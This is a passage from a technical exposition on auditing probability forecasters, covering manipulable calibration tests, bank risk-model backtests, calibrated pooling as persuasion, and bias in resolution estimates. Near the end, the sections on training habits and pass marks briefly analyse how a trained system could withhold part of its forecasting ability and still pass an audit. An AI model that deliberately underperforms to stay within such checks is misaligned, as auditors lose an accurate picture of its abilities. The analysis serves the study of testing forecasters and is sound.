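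Foster and Vohra's theorem shows that calibration tests are manipulable, meaning that a forecaster that knows nothing can pass them. Several researchers extended the result to stricter versions that also check calibration on selected parts of the record. Sandroni, Vovk and Shafer, Olszewski and Sandroni, and Shmaya then showed that it also holds for every test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed. Statisticians call these prequential tests, and almost any audit based on a forecaster's published record is one.

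The argument is similar to the minimax proof for calibration. If the uninformed expert knew the true probabilities, he could report them and would very probably pass, since the test is designed to pass truthful experts. For tests that can be passed after a finite number of outcomes, Olszewski and Sandroni use a minimax theorem to show that he can therefore pass almost as often without that knowledge, by suitably randomizing his choice of theory.

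Keeping the exact test secret doesn't help much either. Olszewski and Sandroni consider an auditor who draws a prequential test at random and an uninformed expert who knows only how the draw works. They show that if a truthful expert is sure to pass the tests, the uninformed one can still pass with high probability, whatever the outcomes. But he can't prepare for every prequential test at once, so these results apply only if he knows the test or how it is chosen.

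A test that an uninformed expert can pass is a problem for someone who wants to pay for expertise. Suppose a buyer offers an expert a reward worth 1 for a theory and a penalty worth 10 if the test rejects it. If the test wrongly rejects a truthful expert 5% of the time, an informed expert expects to gain 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts. The buyer hopes the penalty will deter an uninformed expert. But if the test is manipulable, an uninformed expert can also keep his risk of rejection close to 5%, so he accepts even if he always plans for the worst outcome. The buyer therefore can't tell from an expert's acceptance whether he is informed.

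The results depend on the requirement that a truthful expert should pass whatever the truth is. An auditor could drop that requirement and, for example, fail anyone with a Brier score above 0.15. That would catch the man who says 30% every morning, but if the events were fair coin tosses, a forecaster who knew the exact chances would score about 0.25 and fail too. The auditor could instead compare the Brier score with the score that the forecaster's own probabilities imply. This is fair to a truthful expert, but the man who always says 30% also passes if 30% of the events happen, because his implied and actual scores are both 0.21. A test that requires resolution can detect ignorance only if the auditor has some idea of how predictable the questions are.

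Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, review other ways around the problem. Some researchers restrict the theories an expert may propose, and Fortnow and Vohra limit the uninformed expert's computing power. Kavaler and Smorodinsky compare two experts instead of testing one alone.

### A test that ignorance cannot always pass

Olszewski and Sandroni also constructed a test that is not manipulable, the global category test. It requires more than a record of forecasts, because the expert must submit a complete theory before any outcomes are known. The theory gives the probability of the next event after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes, including sequences that will never occur.

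The tester starts with a fixed list of infinite sequences of outcomes, chosen so that any finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each sequence, the tester uses the expert's theory to calculate how long the record would have to match it for the match to be very unlikely if the theory is true. Suppose the theory is that every event is a fair coin toss. The tester picks a number k, with a higher k making the test more lenient, then looks for a match with the first sequence over k + 1 outcomes, with the second over k + 2 outcomes, and so on. If the theory is true, the chance of a match with the first sequence is 1/2^(k+1), the chance of a match with the second is half that, and the chance of any match is at most 1/2^k. With k = 10, that is less than one in a thousand.

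The full test rejects the theory only if there is a match for every value of k and the real sequence is not itself on the list, so a true theory has no chance of being rejected. An expert who picks a theory at random can't protect himself completely. Each theory he might pick has its own matching length for the first sequence on the list, and some length is long enough for nearly all of them. If the real record follows the first sequence for that long and then departs from it, the record counts as a match against nearly every theory he could have picked. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, however he randomises, he is certain to fail on many possible records.

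An auditor would find this test very hard to run. For 100 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, a complete theory contains about 10³⁰ probabilities, and few forecasters of elections or wars have anything like one. The tester also needs the probability the theory gives to each listed sequence continuing for ever, which no record of published forecasts can show. The full test gives a verdict only after infinitely many outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni show that some versions can reject a theory in finite time, with a small risk of rejecting a true one, but these still require the complete theory.

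Even then, the auditor might not catch an uninformed expert. The test guarantees that such an expert fails on some records, but those records may be very unlikely to occur. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an uninformed expert will probably fail or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not recommend using the test.

### Why calibration still matters to users

Foster and Vohra's theorem can seem useful to someone who relies on forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a forecaster who aims to be calibrated should welcome it, because he can achieve calibration whatever happens. But this is a problem for a tester who wants to know whether the forecaster has any information.

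Calibration is valuable to users because it lets them take the forecast probabilities at face value. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 20 units of inconvenience and getting soaked causes 100. Carrying one is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. In the city where it rained on 90 of 300 days, someone who followed the constant forecast of 30% would carry an umbrella every day, for 20 units of inconvenience a day. Someone who followed the colleague with the weather model, who said 10% on 200 days and 70% on the other 100, would carry one only on the 70% days. They would get soaked on 20 of the other days, but their inconvenience would average only about 13 units a day.

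Suppose the colleague sorted the days the same way but wrote 5% and 15% instead of 10% and 70%. Her resolution would be unchanged, but anyone who trusted her numbers would never carry an umbrella and would pay 30 a day on average. That is worse than following the constant forecaster, who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather. A calibrated forecast can't mislead its users this way, because the stated number is the real frequency of rain for that group of days.

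Calibration also matters when people forecast one another. Foster and Vohra showed that if all the players in a repeated game base their moves on calibrated forecasts of what the others will do, their play settles into correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a signal that may be related to the others' signals, and none could do better by ignoring it.

### Bank risk models under a calibration test

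Bank regulators already run audits that rely heavily on calibration. Banks forecast their value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. A backtest compares these forecasts with actual losses. The simplest kind counts the days when the loss was larger than forecast.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) applied such tests to forecasts for S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the American stock market, on 3,617 trading days from 2008 to the start of 2022. The simplest method, historical simulation, uses the loss that was exceeded on 1% of the previous 250 trading days as its forecast for the next day. GARCH, a standard statistical model, updates its estimate of market volatility after each day's return. The HAR model uses price movements within each day and so has the most information of the three.

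They graded the forecasts with a score suited to loss levels. A day on which the loss exceeds the forecast scores 0.99 times the excess, and any other day scores 0.01 times the distance between the forecast and the actual return. Lower scores are better, and the score splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty terms like those of the Brier score. The p-values come from a test of whether the forecasts are calibrated.

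| Method | Calibration p-value | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |

Historical simulation is the only method that passes the calibration test, but it has by far the worst score. HAR has the best score, and its forecasts distinguish calm days from dangerous ones more than three times as well as those of historical simulation. However, it fails the calibration test most clearly, because losses exceeded its forecast on 2.3% of days instead of 1%.

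Dimitriadis and Puke explain that calibration is much easier to achieve when forecasts are nearly constant than when they vary a lot. Historical simulation changes slowly because each new day replaces only one of the 250 days in its window. It is therefore close to a constant forecaster and reacts slowly when a crisis begins.

Dimitriadis and Puke ran seven different backtests on the 1% forecasts. At the usual 5% significance level, historical simulation passed four of them, while GARCH, HAR and two other models failed all seven. Historical simulation failed the Basel Committee's own test, which counts breaches, the days when losses exceeded the forecast (p = 0.024). It also failed two tests that check whether recent breaches help to predict the next one (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004). A calibration test that uses more information can therefore detect some of the ignorance that a simpler one misses.

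A regulator has good reason to object to the HAR forecasts as they stand, since a bank that relied on them would have suffered unexpectedly large losses more than twice as often as intended. But the fault is mostly in the probabilities attached to them. Removing the miscalibration term would improve HAR's score from 4.018 to 3.748, while historical simulation's would only improve from 5.114 to 5.037. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that rules based on calibration tests could lead banks to replace better forecasts with worse ones.

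## How can an informed forecaster say less than it knows and stay calibrated?

The forecaster with a weather model who says 30% every morning hides everything she knows. She could also hide only part of it by giving one probability to days that she privately rates differently. She remains calibrated if that probability matches how often it rains on those days taken together. This is called pooling, and it can benefit an expert who wants to influence what other people do with her forecasts.

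### An expert with something to gain

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models a repeated game between an expert and a listener. Each day the expert knows the true probability of an event and announces a forecast, which may differ from that probability. The listener doesn't know what generates the events or how the expert chooses her forecasts, but he can compare her past forecasts with the outcomes. If her record passes a calibration test, he treats today's forecast as the true probability and makes the decision that is best for him. His decision also affects her payoff. For example, a financial analyst may earn a commission when a client buys a certain asset.

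The test measures the distance between each probability the expert stated and how often the event happened on the days she stated it, then averages these distances over all the days. The average must stay within a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but not too fast, because honest forecasters also miss by chance. After a single day, someone who said 80% is at least 20 points off, whatever happened. When the expert fails the test, the listener ignores her forecast and she incurs a penalty. Jain and Perchet assume that the penalty is large enough for regular failure to leave her worse off.

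In their example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with 80% probability. A candid expert gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A coarse forecaster says only 60% or 40%, and an extreme forecaster says 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. The table shows all three sets of rain forecasts over ten days, in per cent.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
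|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | wet | dry | dry | dry | dry | dry | wet | wet | wet | wet |
| Candid | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Coarse | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Extreme | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

It rained on four of the five days that the candid expert put at 80%, and on one of the five that she put at 20%. It rained on three of the coarse forecaster's five 60% days and on two of her five 40% days. Both forecasters' numbers match the frequencies exactly, so both pass the test. The extreme forecaster is 20 percentage points off in each of his groups, so he fails at the tolerance of 0.1 that Jain and Perchet use here.

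The Brier scores are 0.16 for the candid expert, 0.24 for the coarse forecaster and 0.20 for the extreme one. The test therefore passes the coarse forecaster and fails the extreme one, who is more accurate. The extreme forecaster sorted the days just as the candid expert did, so both have a RES of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the coarse forecaster. The extreme forecaster's REL of 0.04 offsets half of that 0.08 advantage. The log score would rank him below the coarse forecaster, because he gave zero probability to two outcomes that occurred.

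Someone who knows everything the candid expert knows could produce the coarse forecaster's record just by moving day 10 from the wetter group to the drier one and day 5 the other way. Over these ten days, the two moves happen to give frequencies of exactly 60% and 40%. To keep those frequencies in the long run, she would have to move a third of the days in each group to the other, because ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%.

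### Which records remain calibrated

Jain and Perchet's central result is that the long-run records an informed expert can produce while staying calibrated are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of her candid record. To make one, she divides up the groups in her candid record however she likes, combines the pieces into new groups, and labels each new group with the average of the candid probabilities in it. This leaves the overall average forecast unchanged, and it can bring forecasts closer together but can't spread them apart.

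Every calibrated record is a contraction of this kind. Conversely, the expert can produce any contraction that uses a finite number of different forecasts, while failing the test on a share of days that shrinks toward zero. Jain and Perchet prove this for stationary ergodic processes, which roughly means that the pattern behind the events doesn't drift and long-run frequencies settle down. Those conditions may not hold for elections and wars.

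A forecaster can stay calibrated while claiming less than she knows, but not while claiming more, even if her average forecast is right. In the earlier record of 1,000 questions, the candid forecaster gave 90% to 200 questions, 30% to another 200 and 10% to the remaining 600. Suppose she wanted to say 90% on 250 questions and 10% on 750. Her average forecast would still be 30%, and none of her forecasts would be more extreme than before. But a calibrated record with those forecasts would have a RES of 0.12, and her information supports only 0.096, so she can't find 250 questions on which the event happens 90% of the time.

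### How coarse forecasts can pay

Suppose an asset has an 80% chance of rising on half of all days and a 20% chance on the other half, and an analyst knows which days are which. Her client gains 2 if he buys and the asset rises, and loses 3 if he buys and it doesn't. He breaks even at a 60% chance, so he buys whenever her forecast is at least 60%. She earns a commission each time he buys.

If the forecaster is candid, the client buys on half of the days and gains 0.5 a day on average. But she could forecast a 60% chance of a rise on all of the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and leave the rest at 20%. Her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, because the asset would rise on 60% of the days she pooled. The client would then buy on three quarters of the days, and his average gain would fall to zero.

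Jain and Perchet prove that finding the expert's best long-run payoff always reduces to a one-off problem of this type. Economists call it Bayesian persuasion, after work by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. When there are only two candid forecasts, the expert can solve it by plotting her payoff against the forecast over the range between the two, then drawing the lowest curve that never dips below the plot and never bends upwards. Here her payoff is 0 commissions for forecasts below 60% and 1 for forecasts of 60% or more. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 20% to 1 at 60%. Its height at the average forecast of 50% is 0.75, which is the share of days on which she can make a sale.

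In the usual persuasion problem, the expert must commit in advance to a rule for turning what she learns into messages, and the listener must know that rule. Jain and Perchet's listener knows nothing about the rule, but the calibration test replaces the commitment, because an expert who overstated the probability on the pooled days would fail it.

The client has no obvious reason to complain, because his loss comes from a distinction he never saw. Jain and Perchet show that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run: on the days with a given forecast, no other single action would have served him better. If the client had never bought on the 60% days, he would have gained nothing on them either.

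An uninformed analyst could also pass the test by saying 50% every day, but her client would never buy. Jain and Perchet conclude that information lets an expert gain more from strategic forecasts.

One application is a financial platform that publishes the daily chance that the market is in a good state. The market has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next, so the candid forecasts are 95% and 5%. The platform gains reputation from forecasts far from 50%, but it also gains from the time people spend on it, and they search for longer when the forecast is vague. For some weightings of these two goals, the best policy that stays calibrated is to forecast 85% and 15%.

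The platform does this by randomising its forecasts. When the true chance is 95%, it forecasts 85% with probability 8/9 and 15% with probability 1/9, and when the true chance is 5% it does the reverse. The market is then good on 8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 5% = 85% of the days with an 85% forecast. The platform's Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.1275, while its REL stays at zero. Jain and Perchet chose the payoffs for illustration, so the example shows only that such a policy can be profitable.

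The listener might do no better with a different rule of thumb. In another example, he learns from experience which action has worked best after each of two messages. The expert uses the messages consistently for the first half of the game, then swaps their meanings. He adjusts slowly because he gives old and new experience the same weight. Her average payoff is about 2.55, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

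### Pooling and shrinking

A forecaster can also hold back by shrinking, which moves every probability part of the way towards the base rate. Pooling and shrinking affect the terms of the Brier score very differently. Suppose a blunted forecaster starts from the candid record of 1,000 questions and pools the 90% and 30% groups. Those 400 questions include 180 + 60 = 240 events, so she calls them all 60% and leaves the other 600 at 10%. A second forecaster shrinks each probability halfway towards the 30% base rate, so he says 60% instead of 90% and 20% instead of 10%, and leaves 30% unchanged.

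| Record | Stated probabilities | REL | RES | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0.096 | 0.114 |
| Pooled | 60%, 10% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| Shrunk | 60%, 30%, 20% | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The shrunk forecasts have a better Brier score than the pooled ones but are miscalibrated, so they could fail a calibration test that the pooled ones pass. An auditor can also correct the shrunk forecasts, because the three groups are still separate and recalibration turns 60% back into 90% and 20% back into 10%. This restores the candid forecasts' score of 0.114, and the auditor doesn't need to know why the forecaster shrank the numbers or by how much.

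Recalibration can't help with the pooled forecasts, because 60% is already the right number for the group as a whole. The record doesn't show which 200 questions the forecaster privately put at 90%. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, use the same pair of chances to show that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in more than one way. If half of all events have a 30% chance and half have a 90% chance, the forecaster can say 60% every time or give each event's own chance.

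Pooling reduces resolution less when the merged groups have similar probabilities. If the forecaster had merged the 30% and 10% groups instead, she would have forecast 15% for all 800 questions. Her RES would have fallen only to 0.090, and her Brier score would have risen only to 0.120.

### Why a candid forecaster scores at least as well

A candid forecaster is sufficient for her pooled version, because merging her groups produces the pooled forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg brought sufficiency to forecasting in the early 1980s, drawing on David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Blackwell showed that if one experiment's results can be turned into another's by adding noise, every decision-maker can do at least as well using the first experiment.

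DeGroot and Fienberg also used the term "refinement" to compare calibrated forecasters. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) adapts their example of two weather forecasters. The least refined forecaster always gives the base rate, while the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Pooling moves a forecaster towards always giving the base rate.

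A calibrated forecaster's average score on a group of questions is the entropy of the probability she gave them. Under every proper scoring rule, the entropy of an average probability is at least as high as the average of the separate entropies, so merging groups can't improve the expected score. For the Brier score, the 90% and 30% groups have entropies of 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15, while the merged group at 60% has an entropy of 0.24. Pooling raises the average score by 0.09 on the 400 merged questions, or by 0.036 over all 1,000.

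RES falls by the same amount. Bröcker proves that the loss of resolution always equals the average divergence between the merged group's frequency and the original groups' frequencies. Under the log score, pooling lowers RES from 0.229 to 0.147.

The pooled forecaster would still pass if an auditor measured calibration with another proper score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a forecaster who is calibrated in the ordinary sense is also calibrated in a broader sense based on proper scoring rules.

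This ranking holds only if the better-informed forecaster is calibrated. Bröcker points out that poor calibration can outweigh an advantage in resolution. The always-wrong forecaster, who could imitate anyone who answered the same questions, is an extreme case.

### Reputation and contests

A forecaster may hold back even if she doesn't care what anyone does with her forecasts. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies forecasters who want to appear well informed. Suppose the common expectation is 2% economic growth, and an economist's private data suggest 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, her honest forecast is 3%.

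If the forecaster publishes 3%, clients who expect honesty will work backwards and conclude that her data indicated 4%. They will later judge her talent by how close that 4% was to actual growth. She expects growth of about 3%, so she publishes a forecast of 2.5% to make them believe that her data indicated 3%.

This is shrinking, and clients who knew about it could undo it. But the forecaster would then have a reason to shade her forecast further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that clients cannot infer her data exactly in any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by behaving differently. Any equilibrium involves some pooling, where she gives the same forecast for different data.

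In one such equilibrium, she reveals only whether her data were above or below the common expectation. If the uncertainty around that expectation and the noise in her data both have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, clients read "high" as a forecast of 2.56% and "low" as 1.44%. Read this way, the forecasts have no systematic error. But because she wants to look well informed, they reduce the mean squared error, relative to using the common expectation alone, by only 64% as much as honest forecasts would.

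The result depends on how clients judge the economist. If they committed in advance to judging her by the size of her errors, she would do best to forecast honestly. The result also depends on her not knowing how talented she is. If she knew she was good, she would have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed forecasters tend to stray further from the common expectation.

A contest that rewards only the closest forecast can also make a forecaster bolder than its information justifies, because a forecaster who makes a bold forecast and turns out to be right shares the prize with fewer rivals. With a very large number of contestants, the economist in the example would forecast 3.24% instead of 3%.

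*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and an interest in the listener's decision in a single model. The evidence is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Eric Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues in which forecasts tended to be too far from the common expectation, which suggests exaggeration rather than caution. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) reports a laboratory test of the reputation theory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful, but the standard theory did not predict two other patterns in the results.

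### Habits left by training

People often answer 50% when they feel they know little about a question, although that feeling is a poor guide to their accuracy. A machine could learn a similar habit if its training penalised confident mistakes more than a proper score does.

Suppose developers train a system to lower its Brier score but add a penalty of 0.2 whenever a forecast above 80% turns out wrong. If the system's information supports 90%, reporting 90% has an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. Reporting 80% has an expected loss of only 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, because it avoids the penalty. Reporting 80% also gives the lower expected loss for every other probability between 80% and about 92%. Above that, the system does better to report the probability its information supports.

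The training would therefore make the forecaster say 80% for a range of probabilities. Those forecasts would be miscalibrated, because more than 80% of the events would happen. An auditor could correct the 80% figure but couldn't separate the questions again. A cap on extreme forecasts, like the caps some prize-winning bots used, has the same effect.

### Scores, pass marks and slack

Foster and Hart argue that experts should be tested by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone. Such a test deters pooling and shrinking only to the extent that the forecaster is trying to score well. A forecaster with other goals will weigh those goals against a worse score.

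The analyst's candid forecasts have a Brier score of 0.16 and her pooled forecasts score 0.22, so pooling worsens her score by 0.06 a day, but it earns her an extra quarter of a commission. If her client also paid her in proportion to her accuracy, and still required her to stay calibrated, she would pool unless a full point of improvement in the Brier score was worth more than about four commissions. An auditor who doesn't know what a forecaster stands to gain by pooling can't tell how large the reward for accuracy needs to be.

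A pass mark gives even less protection, because a forecaster gains nothing by doing better than it requires. If an auditor approves everyone who scores below 0.16 on the 1,000 questions, the forecaster passes with either her candid forecasts (0.114) or her pooled ones (0.150). A forecaster whose best possible score is 0.159 can hold back almost nothing and still pass, but one that could reach 0.05 can hold back a lot. So if the auditor sets the mark at the level of the best human forecasters, a system that can beat them may withhold some of its advantage and still pass.

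A forecaster can also use the tolerance in a calibration test to withhold information. Suppose the analyst's client accepts an average gap of 5 percentage points between her forecasts and the frequencies. She can then pool all the 80% days with three quarters of the 20% days and forecast 60% on each, although the asset rises on only 54% of them. The client buys on seven days out of eight and loses 0.25 a day on average. Her REL is only 0.003, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance.

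Feng and Tang work out how an expert would best use a tolerance for calibration error when her payoff depends only on the forecast and not on the type of event. Her highest forecasts are too high, her lowest are too low, and those in between are perfectly calibrated. Feng and Tang also find that a stricter tolerance doesn't always help the listener. In one example, the listener is better off when the expert uses her best strategy under a small permitted error than when she uses her best strategy under perfect calibration.

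## How are sharpness and resolution measured from a finite record?

An auditor can measure sharpness before any outcomes are known, so it could serve as an early estimate of resolution. The two are equal if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but they can differ greatly if it isn't. Even after the outcomes are known, an auditor can easily overestimate resolution, because luck alone makes outcome frequencies differ between groups of questions.

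### When sharpness equals resolution

For yes-or-no questions, sharpness is the variance of the stated probabilities:

sharpness = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability stated for question i and p̄ is the average of all N stated probabilities. The candid forecaster who said 90%, 30% or 10% on each of 1,000 questions has an average forecast of 30% and a sharpness of 0.096. Her RES is also 0.096. RES is the variance of the event frequencies around the base rate, and perfect calibration makes each frequency equal to the stated probability, so the two variances are the same. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the general rule, which is that RES is the variance of the probabilities after recalibration.

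In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They were considering forecasts of a whole distribution, such as the range of temperatures possible tomorrow, where a sharp forecast is a narrow one. For a yes-or-no question, a narrow forecast is a probability p close to 0 or 1. If the average forecast p̄ is fixed, forecasts that are narrower on average also vary more from one another, because the average of p(1 − p), which is smaller for narrower forecasts, equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the forecasts.

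Pohle (2020) recounts in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that the principle began as a conjecture, which Tsyplakov proved in 2011 for perfectly calibrated forecasters. The proof is short for yes-or-no questions. When REL is zero, the Brier score is UNC minus sharpness, so the sharpest of several calibrated forecasters has the best score.

Without calibration the principle fails. Suppose a forecaster picks 250 of the 1,000 questions at random and gives them 90%, then gives 10% to the other 750, and events happen at the base rate of 30% in both groups. His average forecast of 30% matches the base rate, and his sharpness is 0.12, higher than the candid forecaster's. But his RES is zero, his REL is 0.12 and his Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.21 he would have scored by saying 30% every time.

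| Forecaster | Sharpness | RES | REL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Candid | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Overconfident (100%, 30%, 0%) | 0.150 | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.122 |
| Shrunk (60%, 30%, 20%) | 0.024 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Random (90% or 10%) | 0.120 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.330 |

The candid, overconfident and shrunk forecasters sort the questions identically, but their sharpness ranges from 0.024 to 0.150. An auditor who ranked forecasters by sharpness alone would place the random forecaster above the candid one and the shrunk forecaster near the bottom.

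A second way of splitting the Brier score, published by Yates in 1982, shows what sharpness costs. Merkle and Hartman describe it alongside Murphy's. In the notation used here it is

Brier = UNC + Var(p) + (p̄ − b)² − 2 Cov(p, y),

where Var(p) is sharpness and Cov(p, y) is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which is positive when the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen. Spreading out the forecasts makes the score worse unless the covariance makes up for it. The random forecaster's covariance is zero, so his spread adds its full 0.12. The candid forecaster's covariance is 0.096, so her spread costs 0.096 and earns back twice that.

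Pohle replaces the sharpness principle with one that also covers miscalibrated forecasters: forecasters should seek both high resolution and low miscalibration. He argues that they often face a trade-off between the two. For the Brier score, the principle follows directly from Murphy's formula.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses "sharpness" differently, to mean the refinement score, UNC − RES. A better forecaster has less "sharpness" in that sense, so an auditor should check the formula before comparing published figures.

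### Why a short record flatters an ignorant forecaster

Suppose 100 events each have a 30% chance of happening, and a forecaster who can't tell them apart puts them at random into ten groups of ten. His true resolution is zero. But the number of events that happen will vary by chance, from one in some groups to five in others, and a group's frequency will typically be 14 or 15 percentage points away from 30%.

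The average squared distance from 30% is UNC divided by the size of a group, or 0.21/10 = 0.021. RES measures distance from the observed base rate, which moves with the luck of the whole sample, and this removes a tenth of the total. With K groups and N questions, the expected RES of a forecaster with no information is

(K − 1) × UNC/N,

which here is 9 × 0.21/100 = 0.019. That is a fifth of the candid forecaster's resolution, and it comes entirely from chance. With 1,000 questions, it falls to 0.0019.

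More groups make the problem worse. A random-number generator that gave forecasts to six decimal places would almost never repeat one, so every question would form its own group. The event frequency in each group would be 0% or 100%, so RES would equal UNC and the generator would appear to have perfect resolution.

Chance also inflates REL. Suppose the same forecaster labels his ten groups with ten different probabilities, all very close to 30%. He is almost perfectly calibrated, but his expected REL is 0.021. The inflation in REL and RES nearly cancels in the Brier score, which stays at about 0.21 on average. An auditor who looked only at the separate terms could therefore mistake an ignorant, calibrated forecaster for an informed, poorly calibrated one.

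*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) describes this bias as excessive optimism about recalibration. The usual calculation corrects the forecasts using event frequencies from a set of outcomes, then scores them on those same outcomes, so it overstates how much the same correction would improve future forecasts. An auditor with enough questions can avoid this by taking the frequencies from one half of the record and scoring the corrected forecasts on the other half.

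### Subtracting the expected luck

With a smaller record, the auditor can estimate how much luck has added and subtract it. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a correction that Ferro and Fricker published in 2012. For each group with at least two questions, the auditor computes

sₖ² = nₖ fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1),

the usual estimate of how much outcomes vary within the group. The corrected terms are

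REL′ = REL − (1/N) Σ sₖ²

RES′ = RES − (1/N) Σ sₖ² + b(1 − b)/(N − 1).

For the forecaster who randomly assigned 100 questions to ten groups, the first adjustment to RES averages −0.021 and the second 0.0021. Together they cancel the 0.0189 he gained by luck. The correction doesn't work for groups with a single question, so an auditor could use it to expose the random-number generator only after combining similar forecasts into wider groups, called bins.

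Siegert tested the correction in a simulation where he knew the true values. The events had chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%, and the forecaster stated each chance correctly, except that she said 100% when the chance was 55%. Her true RES was 0.0292. On average over 100 simulated records of 250 forecasts each, the ordinary estimate of RES was 0.0032 too high and the corrected estimate was 0.0003 too low.

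The correction did not reduce the variation between records. Estimates of RES had a standard deviation of about 0.0085 with or without it, nearly three times the bias it removed. An estimate of the forecaster's resolution from a single record of 250 forecasts could therefore easily have fallen anywhere between about 0.012 and 0.046. Siegert also notes that corrected estimates can fall below zero, which is impossible for the true values. A slightly negative RES′ is best read as no evidence of resolution.

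### Recalibration without chosen bins

An auditor who uses bins has to decide, for example, whether forecasts of 61% and 64% belong together, and the choice can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted event frequencies against stated probabilities for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger. The plots for one forecasting method changed drastically between nine, ten and eleven equal bins. Binning also treats different forecasts as the same, so the three terms may no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

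Their alternative, called CORP, determines the bins from the data. It applies the rule that Prati and Johari describe, under which the recalibrated probability can't fall as the stated probability rises. The auditor sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each outcome in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event frequency than the next group up, the auditor merges the two, continuing until no such pair remains. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The table shows the result for six forecasts.

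| Stated probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

The event forecast at 20% happened and the one at 30% did not, so those two questions merge at 50%. The event forecast at 40% did not happen either, and its 0% is below 50%, so it joins the group, which ends at 33%. Recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.183 to 0.111. The miscalibration term is the difference, 0.072, and the resolution term is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139. With this method, the terms always combine to give the original score, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative.

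Even a respected forecaster can be far from calibrated, as CORP shows for the Niamey forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs with rain can serve as the probability of rain. CORP assigned a recalibrated probability of 48% to every forecast from 40% to 81%, so rain was no more frequent when about four fifths of the runs had rain than when two fifths did.

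The method chooses the bins that give the best recalibrated score, under the rule that the observed frequency must not fall as the forecast probability rises. This removes the auditor's discretion, but it tends to overstate resolution because the bins are chosen after the outcomes are known. A forecaster who guesses at random still gets an expected resolution of about 0.009 on 100 questions about events that each have a 30% chance of happening. The resolution in the six-question example could easily be luck.

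The method includes consistency bands to help separate real miscalibration from luck. The auditor assumes that every stated probability is correct, repeatedly simulates outcomes from those probabilities, and measures how far the recalibrated curve usually strays from the stated probabilities. To check resolution, the auditor can similarly shuffle the real outcomes among the questions. Shuffling breaks any link between forecasts and outcomes, so the remaining resolution is what an ignorant forecaster would get by luck. Both checks assume that the questions are independent or at least interchangeable.

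### A straight line and a significance test

Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate with a straight line instead. The auditor fits the outcomes to a + c × p by ordinary regression and treats the fitted value as the recalibrated probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a = 0 and c = 1. For the Brier score, the resolution term becomes

Cov(p, y)²/Var(p).

For the shrunk forecaster this is 0.048²/0.024 = 0.096, exactly her RES, because a straight line can undo shrinking. For the overconfident forecaster it is 0.0957, slightly below his RES, because his three points are not quite on a line. The line may slope downwards, so under this method, unlike CORP, a forecaster who is reliably wrong gets full credit for resolution. But a forecaster whose 50% events happened more often than his 10% or 90% events could show no resolution by this measure.

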